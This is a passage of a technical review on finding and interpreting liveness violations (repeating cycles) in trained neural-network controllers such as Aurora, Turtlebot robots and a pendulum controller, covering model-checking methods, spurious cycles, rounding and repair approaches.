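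Hosseini and colleagues warn that approximate sets could make the algorithm report a false violation, so they restrict it to exact methods. That restriction doesn't help here, because the sets in the example are exact.

The correct test is no harder to write. For the growing number, it uses one starting value x and requires x + 0.5t = x + 0.5s for two different times t and s, which is impossible. The set test in effect uses two starting values, x and y, and requires x + 0.5t = y + 0.5s, which is easy to satisfy. Hosseini and colleagues' constraints for time t already contain variables for every earlier time, so a program could get the right answer by adding the equality to them directly.

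Their program may have done that. They report results for Algorithm 3 on a pendulum that a controller should swing upright from an uncertain starting position, and the printed test could raise false alarms in this setting. The paper announces a release of the source code, but the pseudocode alone doesn't establish which test produced the results. Each reported violation needs to be checked for a single path that returns to an earlier state.

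### Saving a state instead of comparing all of them

The bounded query can compare xk with every earlier state because all of them appear in the formula. A program that explores a system step by step usually has access only to the current state and the next one, so it can't make this comparison. Biere, Artho and Schuppan (2002) solved this problem in *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking* by adding a memory to the model, which turns the search for a cycle into a search for a single bad state.

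The 2006 paper by Biere and colleagues gives the full construction. The enlarged state contains the system's current state, room for one saved state, and a few true-or-false flags. The model may copy the state it is leaving into the free space once during a run, at any step, so the search has to consider every possible step. After the copy, a flag records whether a good state has occurred since the saved one. The model reports an error if the current state equals the saved state and no good state has occurred in between.

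For the overshooting controller, saving the position −0.3 leads to an error two steps later:

| Current position | Saved position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | none | |
| −0.3 | none | |
| 0.3 | −0.3 | |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | error |

If the model saves 0.7 instead, the run never returns to that position and no error occurs. One successful guess is enough, because a safety property fails as soon as any run reaches a bad state. In general, the enlarged model can reach an error exactly when the original system has a lasso whose loop contains no good state. This checks whether good states occur "again and again". To check whether one occurs "at least once", the flag has to cover the whole run, including the part before the saved state.

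Any method for safety properties now applies to liveness as well, including methods that prove a bad state unreachable. However, the number of state variables roughly doubles. For a neural controller, the extra variables add comparatively little computation, because the saved state never passes through the network. Aurora's state would grow from 30 numbers to 60, plus the flags, but each step would still need only one evaluation of the controller.

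Biere and colleagues prove that the search doesn't need to save or compare a variable if the environment chooses it at each step independently of everything else and it doesn't affect whether a state is good. Suppose the current gust of wind in a drone model meets both conditions. If the drone returns to the same position and speed in a different gust, the search can still report a cycle, because the environment could have produced the original gust again.

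In Biere and colleagues' experiments on finite-state models, queries written specifically for cycles found violations somewhat faster than the enlarged model did. However, combining the enlarged model with an older method that represents whole sets of states was an efficient way to find the shortest violations. A later paper, *Avoiding the Shoals* by Xia, Cimatti and colleagues, presents rlive, an algorithm for finite-state systems that replaces one liveness check with a sequence of safety checks. Whenever rlive refutes a candidate violation, it adds a constraint derived from the refutation to the model, which narrows the search for the next candidate.

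## What cycles have been found in trained controllers?

In 2021 Eliyahu and colleagues found a cycle in a neural network that controls Internet traffic, and in 2022 Amir and colleagues found hundreds in neural networks that steer a small robot. In 2025 Hosseini and colleagues extended the search to controllers with memory, but their results are harder to interpret.

### A traffic controller that keeps slowing down

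Each of the ten recent observations that Aurora takes as input consists of three numbers:

- the latency gradient, which indicates whether delays are growing or shrinking
- the latency ratio, which is the current delay divided by the shortest delay so far
- the sending ratio, which is the number of packets sent divided by the number that arrive

Aurora has a single output. A positive output raises the sending rate, a negative one lowers it, and zero leaves it unchanged.

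Eliyahu and colleagues wanted to know what the network does when conditions are excellent. By this they meant that in all ten observations the latency gradient is between −0.01 and 0.01, the latency ratio is between 1.00 and 1.01, and the sending ratio is exactly 1. Delays are then steady and within 1% of their minimum, and no packets go missing. They admit that these limits are somewhat arbitrary. Two of their liveness properties concern these conditions:

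| | What must eventually happen | States that are not good | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property 1 | The network changes its rate | Excellent conditions, output exactly 0 | No cycle for any k up to 10 |
| Property 2 | The network raises its rate | Excellent conditions, output 0 or negative | A cycle at k = 2 |

Every state outside these conditions counts as good, so a cycle has to stay within them throughout.

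In the cycle for property 2, the network repeatedly lowers its sending rate despite excellent conditions, until the rate reaches its minimum and stays there. The inputs can repeat while the rate keeps falling because the rate is not one of the 30 inputs. The searches for both properties took only seconds.

Property 1 is much weaker than property 2, because even the slightest decrease satisfies it. But the two results together suggest that the fault may be widespread. If the cycle has one step, all ten observations in the window are the same. The search for property 1 established that no constant observation within the excellent range gives an output of exactly zero. A ReLU network's output changes continuously with its inputs, so it can't be negative for one constant observation and positive for another without being zero somewhere in between. Since the output is negative in the cycle, it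 must be negative for every constant observation in that range, and the network would slow down under every kind of steady, excellent conditions that Eliyahu and colleagues considered. If the cycle alternates between two different observations, this argument doesn't work, and the fault could be narrower.

*Verifying deep-rl-driven systems* (2019), an earlier workshop paper, applied neural-network verification to controllers for congestion control, video streaming and cloud computing. According to Eliyahu and colleagues, it covered only cycles of minimal length, which require a query about a single decision. Their search allowed longer cycles, but the only cycle it found in Aurora appeared at the smallest possible k.

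Further training didn't remove the fault. Eliyahu and colleagues trained the network for seven episodes and checked it along the way. Property 1 passed from the first episode onwards, while property 2 failed at every stage. They suggest that the reward punishes some mistakes so heavily that the network quickly learns to avoid them, but fails to learn other desirable behaviour even after long training.

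They also warn against using the result to judge Aurora's design. They studied only the retrained ReLU version, and different training data could produce a network without the fault. Engineers can also add rules that override the network in situations like this one.

### Robots that turn on the spot

Amir and colleagues studied how to choose among controllers that all do well in training. They trained Turtlebot controllers with three reinforcement-learning algorithms. DDQN learns to predict the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. Reinforce adjusts the network directly, so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. PPO also adjusts the policy, but limits the change in each update.

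Amir and colleagues used 52 random seeds for each algorithm and kept five networks per seed, each trained for a different length of time. This gave 260 controllers per algorithm and 780 in total. Reinforce and PPO produce policies that sample actions from a probability distribution, and the researchers made these deterministic by always taking the action with the highest output. For the original random policies, a cycle would mean only that the robot might keep repeating it.

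The robot has no map, so "the robot reaches the target" is hard to write as a query. Amir and colleagues therefore looked for loops in which the robot turns without ever driving forward, so that its position never changes. They searched for three patterns:

- an alternating loop, in which the robot turns right, then left, then right again
- a left cycle, in which it makes twelve left turns of 30 degrees and so completes a full circle
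- a right cycle, which is the same in the other direction

With the repeated state written twice, the alternating loop has k = 3 and the full cycles have k = 13.

The query for a full cycle contains twelve copies of the network with nine inputs each, or 108 inputs, but few of these are independent. The sensors are 30 degrees apart, so as the robot turns, they always measure distances in the same twelve directions. Those twelve distances, the starting angle and the distance to the target determine all 108 inputs.

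Every distance reading had to be at least 0.2 metres, which leaves the robot room to move. A robot that keeps turning because obstacles surround it therefore doesn't count as a failure.

Amir and colleagues also excluded loops with close decisions. At each step, the output for the chosen turn had to exceed the other outputs by a fixed margin. To set this margin, they recorded the gap between the highest and second-highest outputs during ordinary runs, took the 75th percentile of these gaps, and divided it by the number of decisions in the loop. For PPO the 75th percentile was 4.821, so the margin was about 2.4 for each turn in an alternating loop and about 0.4 for each turn in a full cycle. An UNSAT answer rules out only loops that meet the margin at every step, so the controller could still have a loop with smaller margins.

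The table shows how many of the 260 controllers per algorithm had each kind of loop. Each cell lists the number of loops found, loops ruled out (with the required margin), and queries without an answer.

| Algorithm | Alternating loop | Left cycle | Right cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 260 / 0 / 0 | 56 / 77 / 127 | 56 / 61 / 143 |
| Reinforce | 145 / 115 / 0 | 5 / 185 / 70 | 120 / 97 / 43 |
| PPO | 214 / 45 / 1 | 26 / 198 / 36 | 30 / 198 / 32 |

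Of the 780 controllers, 619 (79%) had an alternating loop, including every controller trained with DDQN. Queries for alternating loops usually took minutes. Queries for full cycles usually took a few hours, and 450 of them reached the 12-hour time limit.

The ranking of the algorithms depends partly on queries that got no answer. Amir and colleagues report full cycles in 44.8% of cases for DDQN, 30.7% for Reinforce and 12.4% for PPO. These are percentages of the queries that got an answer, with two queries per model, although they describe them as percentages of the models. More than half of the 520 DDQN queries got no answer. Depending on how the unanswered queries would have turned out, the true share is between 22% and 73% for DDQN, 24% and 46% for Reinforce, and 11% and 24% for PPO. PPO had at most 124 cycles and Reinforce at least 125, so PPO did better than Reinforce, though possibly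 by only one cycle. DDQN's range overlaps both of the others, so it could rank first or last.

Amir and colleagues also checked whether a controller would collide with an obstacle directly ahead of it or slightly to one side. They found such collisions for 752 of the 780 controllers. Of the other 28, 26 had at least one of the loops. Only two controllers, both trained with PPO, passed all six checks.

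These results don't fit well with the idea that controllers learn to avoid whatever the reward punishes most. The Turtlebot's reward was 3 times the distance it had gained on the target, minus 0.001 per step, with an extra 1 for reaching the target and −1 for a collision. During training, a reward one step later counted for 1% less. The step penalties for turning on the spot forever therefore add up to

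0.001 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.1

which is a tenth of the penalty for one collision. A stuck robot also misses out on the reward for reaching the target, so training does discourage loops. Still, if the size of the direct penalty were decisive, collisions should be much rarer than loops, and they were not.

Longer training could also make a controller worse. Amir and colleagues compared the five networks from each seed and counted how often full cycles were absent at one stage of training but present at a later one. This happened 21 times for DDQN, 10 times for Reinforce and once for PPO. In Aurora, by contrast, the verdicts stayed the same from the first episode to the last. An engineer who checks a robot controller and then continues training it would have to check it again.

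Amir and colleagues compared their verifier with a gradient attack, which starts from one input and repeatedly changes it in the direction that most favours the unwanted action. The attack made 40 small changes from the centre of the allowed range and found 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations that the verifier found. More starting points might have revealed some of the rest. Amir and colleagues did not run the attack on loops, because they consider it unsuitable for properties that span several steps. The comparison therefore does not show how many loops would be missed by a search that needs less computation than the verifier. One obvious search to try is simulating each controller from many random positions and watching for a repeated state.

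Amir and colleagues also ran controllers on a physical Turtlebot and report that the robot collided and looped as the verifier had predicted. They published a video of some runs but don't state how many controllers they tried or how often the predicted behaviour occurred. They add that the loops don't depend on the turning angle matching the sensor spacing, since robots with other turning angles can also get stuck.

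### A pendulum controller with memory

One task Hosseini and colleagues give their recurrent controllers is to swing a pendulum upright. The controller receives the horizontal and vertical position of the pendulum's free end, but not its speed, and applies a torque between −2 and 2. Memory is useful because the controller can estimate the speed from earlier positions.

A state is good if the height y of the free end is at least 1 − ε, where y = 1 is upright. Hosseini and colleagues used ε values of 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01. A pendulum of length 1 can lean up to about 32 degrees from vertical under the loosest tolerance and about 8 degrees under the strictest.

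The experiments covered three networks, each at four tolerances: one with a single recurrent layer of 10 units, one with a single layer of 20, and one with two layers of 10. Each search went up to 20 steps, with a time limit of 10,000 seconds. A fast method that tracks only upper and lower bounds settled none of the twelve cases, so all of them needed the slower exact method. The exact method took between 2,156 and 6,903 seconds for the network with 20 units. For the network with two layers, it took 8,626 seconds at the loosest tolerance and ran out of time at the other three.

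Hosseini and colleagues write that the smallest network performed worst, but they don't describe any individual cycle. Their algorithm, as printed, can report false cycles, so a violation it reports is weaker evidence than the Aurora and Turtlebot results. The experiment does show how computationally demanding the search becomes with memory, even for a network with 20 units.

### How common are such cycles?

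All three studies used small networks and searched for short loops. The Turtlebot controllers have 32 hidden neurons and Aurora has 48, and no search covered loops longer than 20 steps. The Aurora and Turtlebot controllers performed well on average, but Hosseini and colleagues give no success rate for their pendulum controllers.

The 780 Turtlebot networks come from 156 training runs with the same task, reward and architecture, so the 79% rate of getting stuck may not hold for learned controllers in general. Amir and colleagues chose layers of 16 neurons because these performed as well as the 64-neuron layers used in earlier work and were faster to verify. The evidence from Aurora comes from a single network design. Aurora is also the only one of the three systems studied by Eliyahu and colleagues that they searched for cycles. They had to use bounded liveness for the video streamer Pensieve,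 because its state never repeats, and they checked only safety for the job scheduler DeepRM.

The percentage also doesn't measure how often a given controller gets stuck. A verifier returns SAT if even one suitable state exists in the allowed range, however rarely the robot would reach it. A controller with a cycle can therefore still reach its target almost every time.

Every Turtlebot controller succeeded at least 96% of the time during training, so loops, collisions and all other failures together made up at most 4%, which is a rough upper limit on how often loops occurred. Loops could be more frequent in the controllers that Amir and colleagues verified, which were made deterministic after training. During training, the Reinforce and PPO controllers chose their actions partly at random, and one unusual action can break a loop. Eliyahu and colleagues make the same point about random policies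 in general.

Each of the Turtlebot's loops probably belongs to a region of similar situations that also produce loops, at least where the readings are not at the edge of the allowed range. Each chosen turn had to score higher than the other actions by a margin, and the network's outputs change continuously with its inputs, so the robot will usually choose the same turns if the obstacles or the target move slightly. Nobody has measured how large these regions are. One could estimate this by sampling realistic rooms and starting positions, running the deterministic controller in each, and counting how often it returns to an earlier state.

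### What more recent studies test

Recent work has mostly turned to properties other than liveness. Marzari and colleagues' 2026 survey includes a diagram of the usual procedure for verifying a trained policy, which starts with a safety property. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) does address liveness, but through a proof rather than a search for cycles. It proves that a small spacecraft-docking network always docks eventually from anywhere within a bounded region. It also says that current methods can handle only systems with few inputs and actions and fairly simple dynamics.

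*Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) also examines Aurora. Its tool, diffRL, gives two related inputs to two copies of the same network and compares the outputs. It checks for robustness, which means that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output, and monotonicity, which means that the output moves in the expected direction. For example, a higher rate of packet loss should never make the controller send faster.

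Aurora's properties 1 and 2 cover ranges of delays, so Zangooei and colleagues are too narrow when they describe whiRL and similar tools as limited to fixed input points that a person has to choose. But diffRL does cover much larger ranges, and its queries can go to several verifiers. Zangooei and colleagues used three because each can settle some queries that the others can't. Using several verifiers might also answer some of the 450 Turtlebot queries that timed out in 2022.

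However, diffRL doesn't search for cycles, because both kinds of property concern a single decision. Zangooei and colleagues point out that a network can satisfy both by giving the same output for every input. A version of Aurora that lowered its rate for every input would pass both checks and still violate property 2.

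## When is a reported cycle a real failure?

A solver finds a cycle in a model that combines the controller's network with a description of the environment. The real system can differ from this model in several ways, some of which make a reported cycle meaningless while others hardly matter.

### Transitions that cannot happen

Modellers often don't know exactly how the environment responds to an action, or can't express the response in linear constraints. In that case Eliyahu and colleagues deliberately make T an over-approximation, which allows every step the real system can take but may also allow steps that never occur. A cycle that needs one of these impossible steps is spurious.

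An UNSAT answer remains valid when the model over-approximates the system, because every lasso of the system is also a lasso of the model. If the model has no lasso with up to k states, neither does the system. A SAT answer needs a further check unless T is exact.

In the model of the toy network, the system can stay forever in the state where both inputs are 1. This cycle is spurious if the real environment always lowers each input by at least 0.1. Adding that minimum decrease to T removes this cycle and every other one, because both inputs then fall at every step while the output isn't positive.

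Aurora's model also allows steps that may be impossible on a real network. T requires the older observations to move over by one place but lets the newest one take any value in range, even though its three numbers depend on each other in reality. If the latency gradient stays at 0.005, delays are growing, so the latency ratio should rise too, yet the solver may return a one-step cycle in which both stay constant. As the previous section showed, a one-step cycle would mean that Aurora slows down for every constant observation in the excellent range. That includes observations with a gradient of zero, which a steady network can produce, so the failure would be real even if the particular cycle were not. A cycle of two alternating observations would need a separate check.

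A model can also leave out part of the deployed system. Eliyahu and colleagues point out that some of the systems they studied have hand-written checks that override the network in certain situations. If such a check intervenes in one of the cycle's states, the deployed system doesn't follow the cycle. The modeller can avoid this error by including the check in T.

One test is to replay the cycle in a simulator. The tester sets the simulator to x1, runs the controller, and compares each new state with the corresponding state in the solver's cycle. If the simulator is deterministic and its complete state repeats, the simulated system will stay in the loop forever.

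A failed replay is harder to interpret. If the environment can respond in several ways, the simulator may produce a different response from the solver's, so the tester has to force the right one. Setting the simulator to x1 can also be difficult, because the solver returns sensor readings rather than a physical situation. For a Turtlebot that turns on the spot, the tester can build a matching room by placing obstacles at the reported distances. But the simulator is also a model, so if its programmer and the author of T made the same wrong assumption, the replay will succeed even though the real robot will behave differently.

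### Readings that repeat while the system changes

Aurora's state doesn't include its sending rate, so the physical system in the reported cycle doesn't return to an earlier state until the rate reaches its minimum.

The failure is still real, because the rate never rises. The measurements could also plausibly repeat, since a sender that slows down puts less load on the network, which keeps delays short and avoids packet loss. A cycle in which Aurora raised its rate at every step would be spurious. The model could still repeat the same excellent measurements forever, but a real link would fill up and delays would grow.

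Adding the rate to the state would make the cycle harder to find. Suppose the rate halves at each step, from 1,024 packets per second down to a minimum of 1. That takes ten steps and gives eleven different states. The minimum then repeats, so the lasso has k = 12. A search up to k = 10 would miss it, unless the minimum rate is a possible starting state.

Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *C3*, saw a similar failure in a running system. They tested Orca, a learned controller that adjusts the congestion window, a limit on how much data can be in transit at once. A conventional algorithm, TCP Cubic, computes a window, and Orca multiplies it by a factor between 1/4 and 4. On one emulated link, delays were low and Cubic's window was above 100, but Orca kept cutting it to below 50, and the sending rate stayed low for a long time. The run shows that a learned controller can hold its own rate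 down when conditions are good, but a finite run doesn't prove that Orca has a cycle, and Orca is a different controller from Aurora.

Suppose a robot with only short-range distance sensors drives down a long, featureless corridor. Its readings repeat at every step because the side walls look the same and nothing is in range ahead. A search over these readings would report a one-step cycle, although the robot is advancing and will reach the end.

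In both examples, the state omits a variable that changes during the loop. The corridor robot's position matters because it eventually changes the readings and brings the robot to its goal, while Aurora's falling rate does neither. Anyone checking a reported cycle therefore has to ask whether changes in an omitted variable could end the loop.

The Turtlebot results mostly avoid this problem. Amir and colleagues searched for loops in which the robot only turns, so its position stays the same and its heading returns to where it started after an alternating pair of turns or a full circle. But on a physical robot, small errors in the turns could add up and change the sensor readings enough to break the loop.

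### When the environment has a choice

A SAT answer means at least one sequence of responses from the environment keeps the controller away from good states. Whether such a sequence would occur depends on what determines the responses.

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak et al., 2025) uses a three-player game to separate the possibilities. The system player makes the controller's moves, the environment player can choose any allowed response, and the random player picks responses by chance. A search for cycles treats every uncertain response as a move by the environment player.

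Treating a reported cycle as a real failure is right if there is an adversary, such as an attacker who can delay packets to keep a controller slow, or if the conditions behind the cycle persist by themselves. For example, the solver can choose the room in which a Turtlebot gets stuck, but the obstacles then stay where they are. For the alternating loop and the full circle, the equality that closes the loop guarantees that the obstacles stay put, because each direction must give the same reading when it comes back into view.

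In other cases, treating every reported cycle as a failure is too pessimistic. For example, a delivery robot may wait in front of an automatic door. At each step the environment may open the door or keep it shut, so the solver reports a one-step loop in which the robot waits forever. If someone can lock the door, the loop is a real failure, and the robot should look for another route. But if passers-by open the door every few minutes, the robot will get through.

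A fairness assumption can exclude the second case. Under this assumption, an environment that has infinitely many opportunities to make a certain response makes it infinitely often. In a search for lassos, this becomes a condition on the loop. If the door can open in some state of the loop, it must open during at least one of the loop's steps. This condition excludes the waiting loop but allows a loop in which the door opens and shuts again before the robot reacts, which shows that the robot is too slow.

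Fairness assumptions can also hide failures because they set no time limit. If the door opens only once a year, the assumption is true, but the robot is still useless.

For Aurora, the important assumption is that every state outside excellent conditions counts as good, so the requirement amounts to "if conditions stay excellent, the controller eventually raises its rate". If a fairness assumption required conditions to eventually get worse, every controller would satisfy this requirement, and the search would no longer find the fault.

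Real network conditions don't stay excellent forever, so the infinite run may never happen. The cycle still means Aurora can waste capacity for as long as conditions stay excellent.

Real measurements also fluctuate, whereas the observations in a cycle repeat exactly, so noise might break a loop. It can also cause one. Yang and colleagues added random errors of up to 5% to Orca's delay measurements on a link where it had mostly used the available capacity. Orca then kept its window small even when the measured delays were low.

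### Rounding

Neural-network verifiers usually treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round their results. Rounding usually doesn't affect whether a collision occurs, but it might affect whether a cycle does, because a cycle requires two states to be exactly equal.

The overshooting controller, which moves the point by −2x near zero, shows how sensitive a cycle can be. Changing the factor 2, known as the gain, changes what happens after the point reaches −0.3:

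| Gain | Next position near zero | What happens from −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.99 | −0.99x | The point reaches a good state after 110 steps |
| 2 | −x | It alternates between −0.3 and 0.3 |
| 2.1 | −1.1x | It swings wider, then alternates between about 0.483 and −0.517 |

With a gain of 2.1, the point moves from −0.3 to 0.33, −0.363, 0.3993, −0.43923 and 0.483153. From there the displacement would exceed its limit of 1, so the point moves by exactly 1, to −0.516847. The next step takes it back to 0.483153, which closes the cycle.

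The cycle at a gain of 2 disappears if the gain is even slightly smaller, but the one at 2.1 doesn't depend on the exact value. If the gain is 2.11, the point still ends up alternating, only between different positions. The fragile cycle at 2 still matters to a designer, because with a gain of 1.9999999 the point needs about 11 million steps to reach a good state.

Rounding doesn't break this controller's cycle at a gain of 2, because every calculation along the path is exact in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic for any representable starting position between 0.65 and 0.75.

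Rounding can also create a cycle that the real-number model doesn't have. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) note that with 32-bit floating-point numbers, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 because rounding drops the 1. A counter in this format would stop at 2^24 (16,777,216) even if the program kept adding 1.

The order of operations also matters. With 64-bit floating-point numbers, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may change the order from run to run, so a network can give slightly different outputs for the same input. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour in response, and every verifier they tested failed to account for this. They designed these networks to deceive verifiers, so the result doesn't show how often rounding changes the behaviour of an ordinary controller.

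How much rounding matters for a reported cycle depends on how the controller's output affects the next state. The Turtlebot's move depends only on which output is highest. In the loops found for PPO, the output for the chosen turn exceeded the next highest by at least about 2.4 at each step of an alternating loop and about 0.4 at each step of a full circle. Ordinary rounding errors in such a small network are far smaller. The overshooting controller is more sensitive to rounding because its output is added directly to the position, so any error carries into the next state.

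One way to account for rounding is to verify the program code instead of the idealised network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight software verifiers on 912 small programs, ranging from single functions to whole networks. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%. One program computes SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which in exact arithmetic never falls as x rises. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 but about 0.93749994 for a slightly larger x.

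A reported cycle is easier to check than a proof that no cycle exists (an UNSAT answer). The engineer can run the deployed program on the few states in the cycle and see whether it makes the same decisions. The proof covers infinitely many states, so a few runs can't confirm that it also holds for the deployed program.

### Policies that choose at random

A policy that picks its actions at random may leave a loop on any lap. If the chance of leaving is at least p > 0 on each lap, the chance of staying for n laps is at most (1 − p)^n. This approaches zero as n grows, so the policy leaves the loop with probability 1.

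The delay can still be long. Many random policies use the softmax function, which makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to the power of its output. Suppose a Turtlebot policy does this and, in an alternating loop, the chosen turn leads both other actions by 2.4, the smallest margin that Amir and colleagues accepted for this kind of loop with PPO. The robot then chooses that turn with a probability of

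1 / (1 + 2e^(−2.4)) ≈ 0.85

and completes between two and three laps on average before it does something else. With a margin of 10, it would complete about 5,500 laps, or 11,000 turns.

The chance of leaving also has to stay above some fixed positive level. If it were 1/4 on the first lap, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on, the controller would stay in the loop forever with probability 1/2. A fixed policy that returns to exactly the same state has the same chance of leaving on every lap if the environment responds the same way. A policy that is still learning might not, because each repetition could make it more likely to choose the same action again.

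A robot that leaves a loop may still never reach a good state, because it may return to the loop or enter another one. But if the system has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and a good state can be reached from every state the system can get into, then the robot will reach a good state with probability 1.

Anand and colleagues distinguish "surely" meeting a requirement, where every possible run meets it, from "almost surely" meeting it, where runs meet it with probability 1. A random policy with a loop fails the stricter standard but may pass the weaker one. The designer has to decide which standard the task needs, and may also want a time limit, because a spacecraft that docks with probability 1 can still run out of fuel first.

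### What can be done about a real cycle?

Engineers can choose another trained controller, add a rule that overrides the network, or train the network again.

Choosing another controller requires many candidates. In the Turtlebot study, only two of the 780 controllers passed all six checks for loops and collisions. Amir and colleagues then measured how far away an obstacle straight ahead had to be for each of the two to drive forward, and one required twice the distance of the other. They warn that an overly cautious robot may fail to reach a target close to an obstacle, so a controller that passes the checks can still make poor progress.

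An override rule leaves the network unchanged. *Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-Based Modeling* (Katz, 2020) describes one for Custard, a learned congestion controller. If the network's inputs and output have been the same for ten rounds, the rule blocks that output once, and the system takes the action with the next-highest score. Another version blocks the output with a small probability in every round, so it eventually blocks it with probability 1.

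Neither version guarantees progress. The action with the next-highest score may be just as unhelpful. For example, it may also fail to raise the sending rate. The ten-round rule would also miss the alternating Turtlebot, whose inputs and outputs change at every step. Even a rule that forces Aurora to raise its rate once after every ten reductions might not help much. Aurora would meet the requirement to raise its rate repeatedly, but the rate could still fall overall.

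Rules can also conflict. In one of Katz's examples, a network has two possible actions. One rule forces the second action for certain inputs, and another blocks the second action after it has occurred three times in a row. If such an input arrives three times, the rules block both actions and the system stops. Katz recommends using a verifier to check for such deadlocks whenever someone adds a rule. He implemented rules for two systems but didn't measure whether they improved performance.

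Other methods specify the goal instead of counting repetitions. In *Keeping Behavioral Programs Alive*, Yaacov, Elyasaf and Weiss (2024) let programmers mark states where a task is still incomplete as "must-finish". Their method then chooses actions so that no part of the program stays in such states forever. Anand and colleagues designed a shield, a program that adjusts a controller's actions while it runs. It makes actions that lead towards a good state more likely, and a user can set how strongly it intervenes. The robot in their experiments moves on a small grid. The shield needs a known graph of the possible transitions, which Aurora's continuous measurements don't provide.

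Retraining is meant to correct the network itself. Eliyahu and colleagues suggest adding counterexamples to the training data, but they didn't test this for cycles. It's also unclear from a cycle which decision was wrong. In the Turtlebot's alternating loop, changing either turn might be enough, so the engineer or the training method has to choose one.

Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming*, trained Turtlebot controllers with hand-written rules instead of counterexamples from a solver. One rule forbids a left turn directly after a right turn and vice versa. Another forbids turning more than 180 degrees in one direction, and the third forbids turning when the way to a target straight ahead is clear. Each violation during training added to a cost that the algorithm tried to keep low while increasing the reward.

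They then verified 60 controllers trained in this way and 60 trained without the rules. All 120 had a success rate of at least 85%. Each cell gives the number of controllers that violated the rule, followed by the number proved to follow it and the number of queries that timed out:

| Rule | Trained without the rules | Trained with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| No back-and-forth turns | 60 / 0 / 0 | 22 / 38 / 0 |
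| No turns of more than 180 degrees | 51 / 0 / 9 | 0 / 41 / 19 |
| No turning when the way is clear | 60 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 34 / 17 |

An alternating loop contains back-and-forth turns, so the 38 controllers that follow the first rule can't have one for the inputs the query covered. The other 22 may or may not have one, because a single change of direction is enough to break the rule. Training with the rules also raised the average success rate from about 87% to 95%. The forbidden behaviour almost disappeared in simulation, but the verifier still found it in more than a third of the controllers.

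Yang and colleagues use the verifier during training. One of their requirements for Orca is that the controller must not shrink its window when delays are short. At each training step, the verifier computes a range that contains every possible output for a set of inputs, and the reward rises with the share of this range that meets the requirement. To evaluate the trained controllers, they divided the range of delays into 50 parts and checked each one. On average, the verifier could prove the requirement for 14% to 43% of the parts with the original Orca, depending on the type of test, and for 67% to 75% after the new training. The remaining parts could still contain failures. A controller that never changed its window would also meet this requirement, so meeting it doesn't guarantee progress.

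An engineer could also alternate between searching for a counterexample and retraining until it is gone. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) proves that this process doesn't always end. It constructs a network for which each repair can leave a new counterexample, although other repair choices for the same network succeed.

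## What if the system never returns to exactly the same state?

In a system with infinitely many states, a run can avoid good states forever without visiting any state twice, so a search for cycles will miss it. Eliyahu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to their definition of a liveness violation that bounded model checking can't detect such runs, and they leave the problem to future work.

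### Two runs that never repeat

Suppose a point should reach position 2 or beyond, but its controller moves it half the remaining distance towards 1 at each step. The next position is x' = (x + 1)/2, so a run from 0 goes 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.9375, and the position after n steps is 1 − 1/2^n. The position rises at every step but stays below 1, so it never repeats and never reaches 2. The run violates the liveness property, but the cycle query is UNSAT for every k.

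A simulation of this system would find a cycle, because a computer stores only finitely many numbers. In 64-bit arithmetic, the point rounds to exactly 1 at the 54th step and stays there. A solver that works with real numbers can't find this cycle at any bound.

The choice of initial states matters too. Position 1 is a fixed point, since (1 + 1)/2 = 1, so if the point could start there, the query would find a one-step cycle at k = 2. Leike and Heizmann (2016), in *Geometric Nontermination Arguments*, prove a general result of this kind for loops that may start anywhere and whose steps must satisfy a set of linear equations and non-strict inequalities all at once. Such a loop has an endless run within a bounded region exactly when it has a fixed point. The proof averages the first n states of the run. For large n, shifting the run by one step hardly changes this average, so the average comes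 ever closer to being its own successor. A limit of such averages is a fixed point.

The second example has no fixed point outside the goal. A point (a, b) in the plane moves to

(0.6a − 0.8b, 0.8a + 0.6b)

which rotates it by about 53.13 degrees around the origin. The good states form a disc of radius 0.5 around the origin. From (1, 0) the point moves to (0.6, 0.8), then (−0.28, 0.96), then (−0.936, 0.352). It always stays at distance 1 from the origin, like a drone that circles its landing pad without approaching it.

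The point never returns to a state it has already visited. After the start, its second coordinates are 4/5, 24/25, 44/125 and so on. If the numerators of the two coordinates at some step are p and q, the next ones are 3p − 4q and 4p + 3q. The first numerators after the start are 3 and 4, and whenever p and q leave remainders of 3 and 4 on division by 5, so do the next two. The second coordinate is therefore never zero again, so the point never returns to (1, 0). It can't repeat a later state either, because undoing the same number of rotations from both visits would show that it had also returned to (1, 0). This means the rotation angle is not a rational multiple of π.

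Averaging doesn't help here, because the average of points around the circle approaches the centre, which is a good state. Leike and Heizmann's result applies only when the set of non-good states is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The non-good states here are the area outside a disc, which isn't convex.

### Counters

Some systems can't repeat a state because the state includes a counter. If the overshooting controller's state also recorded the step number, its run would be (0.7, 1), (−0.3, 2), (0.3, 3), (−0.3, 4) and so on. The point would still alternate between −0.3 and 0.3 forever, but no two states would be equal.

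Pensieve, the video streamer, has such a counter. A server stores each video in chunks of four seconds, in several resolutions, and Pensieve chooses the resolution of the next chunk. One of its inputs is the number of chunks left, which falls by one at every step. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore replaced the cycle query with a weaker one, which they call bounded liveness:

- I(x1)
- T(xi, xi+1) for every i from 1 to k − 1
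- not G(xi) for every i from l to k

This query drops the equality that closes the cycle. The first l − 1 states may be good or not, which gives the controller time to settle. With l = 1, SAT means that some run has no good state among its first k states, and UNSAT means that every run visits a good state within its first k states, which proves the "at least once" requirement.

### What the search found in Pensieve

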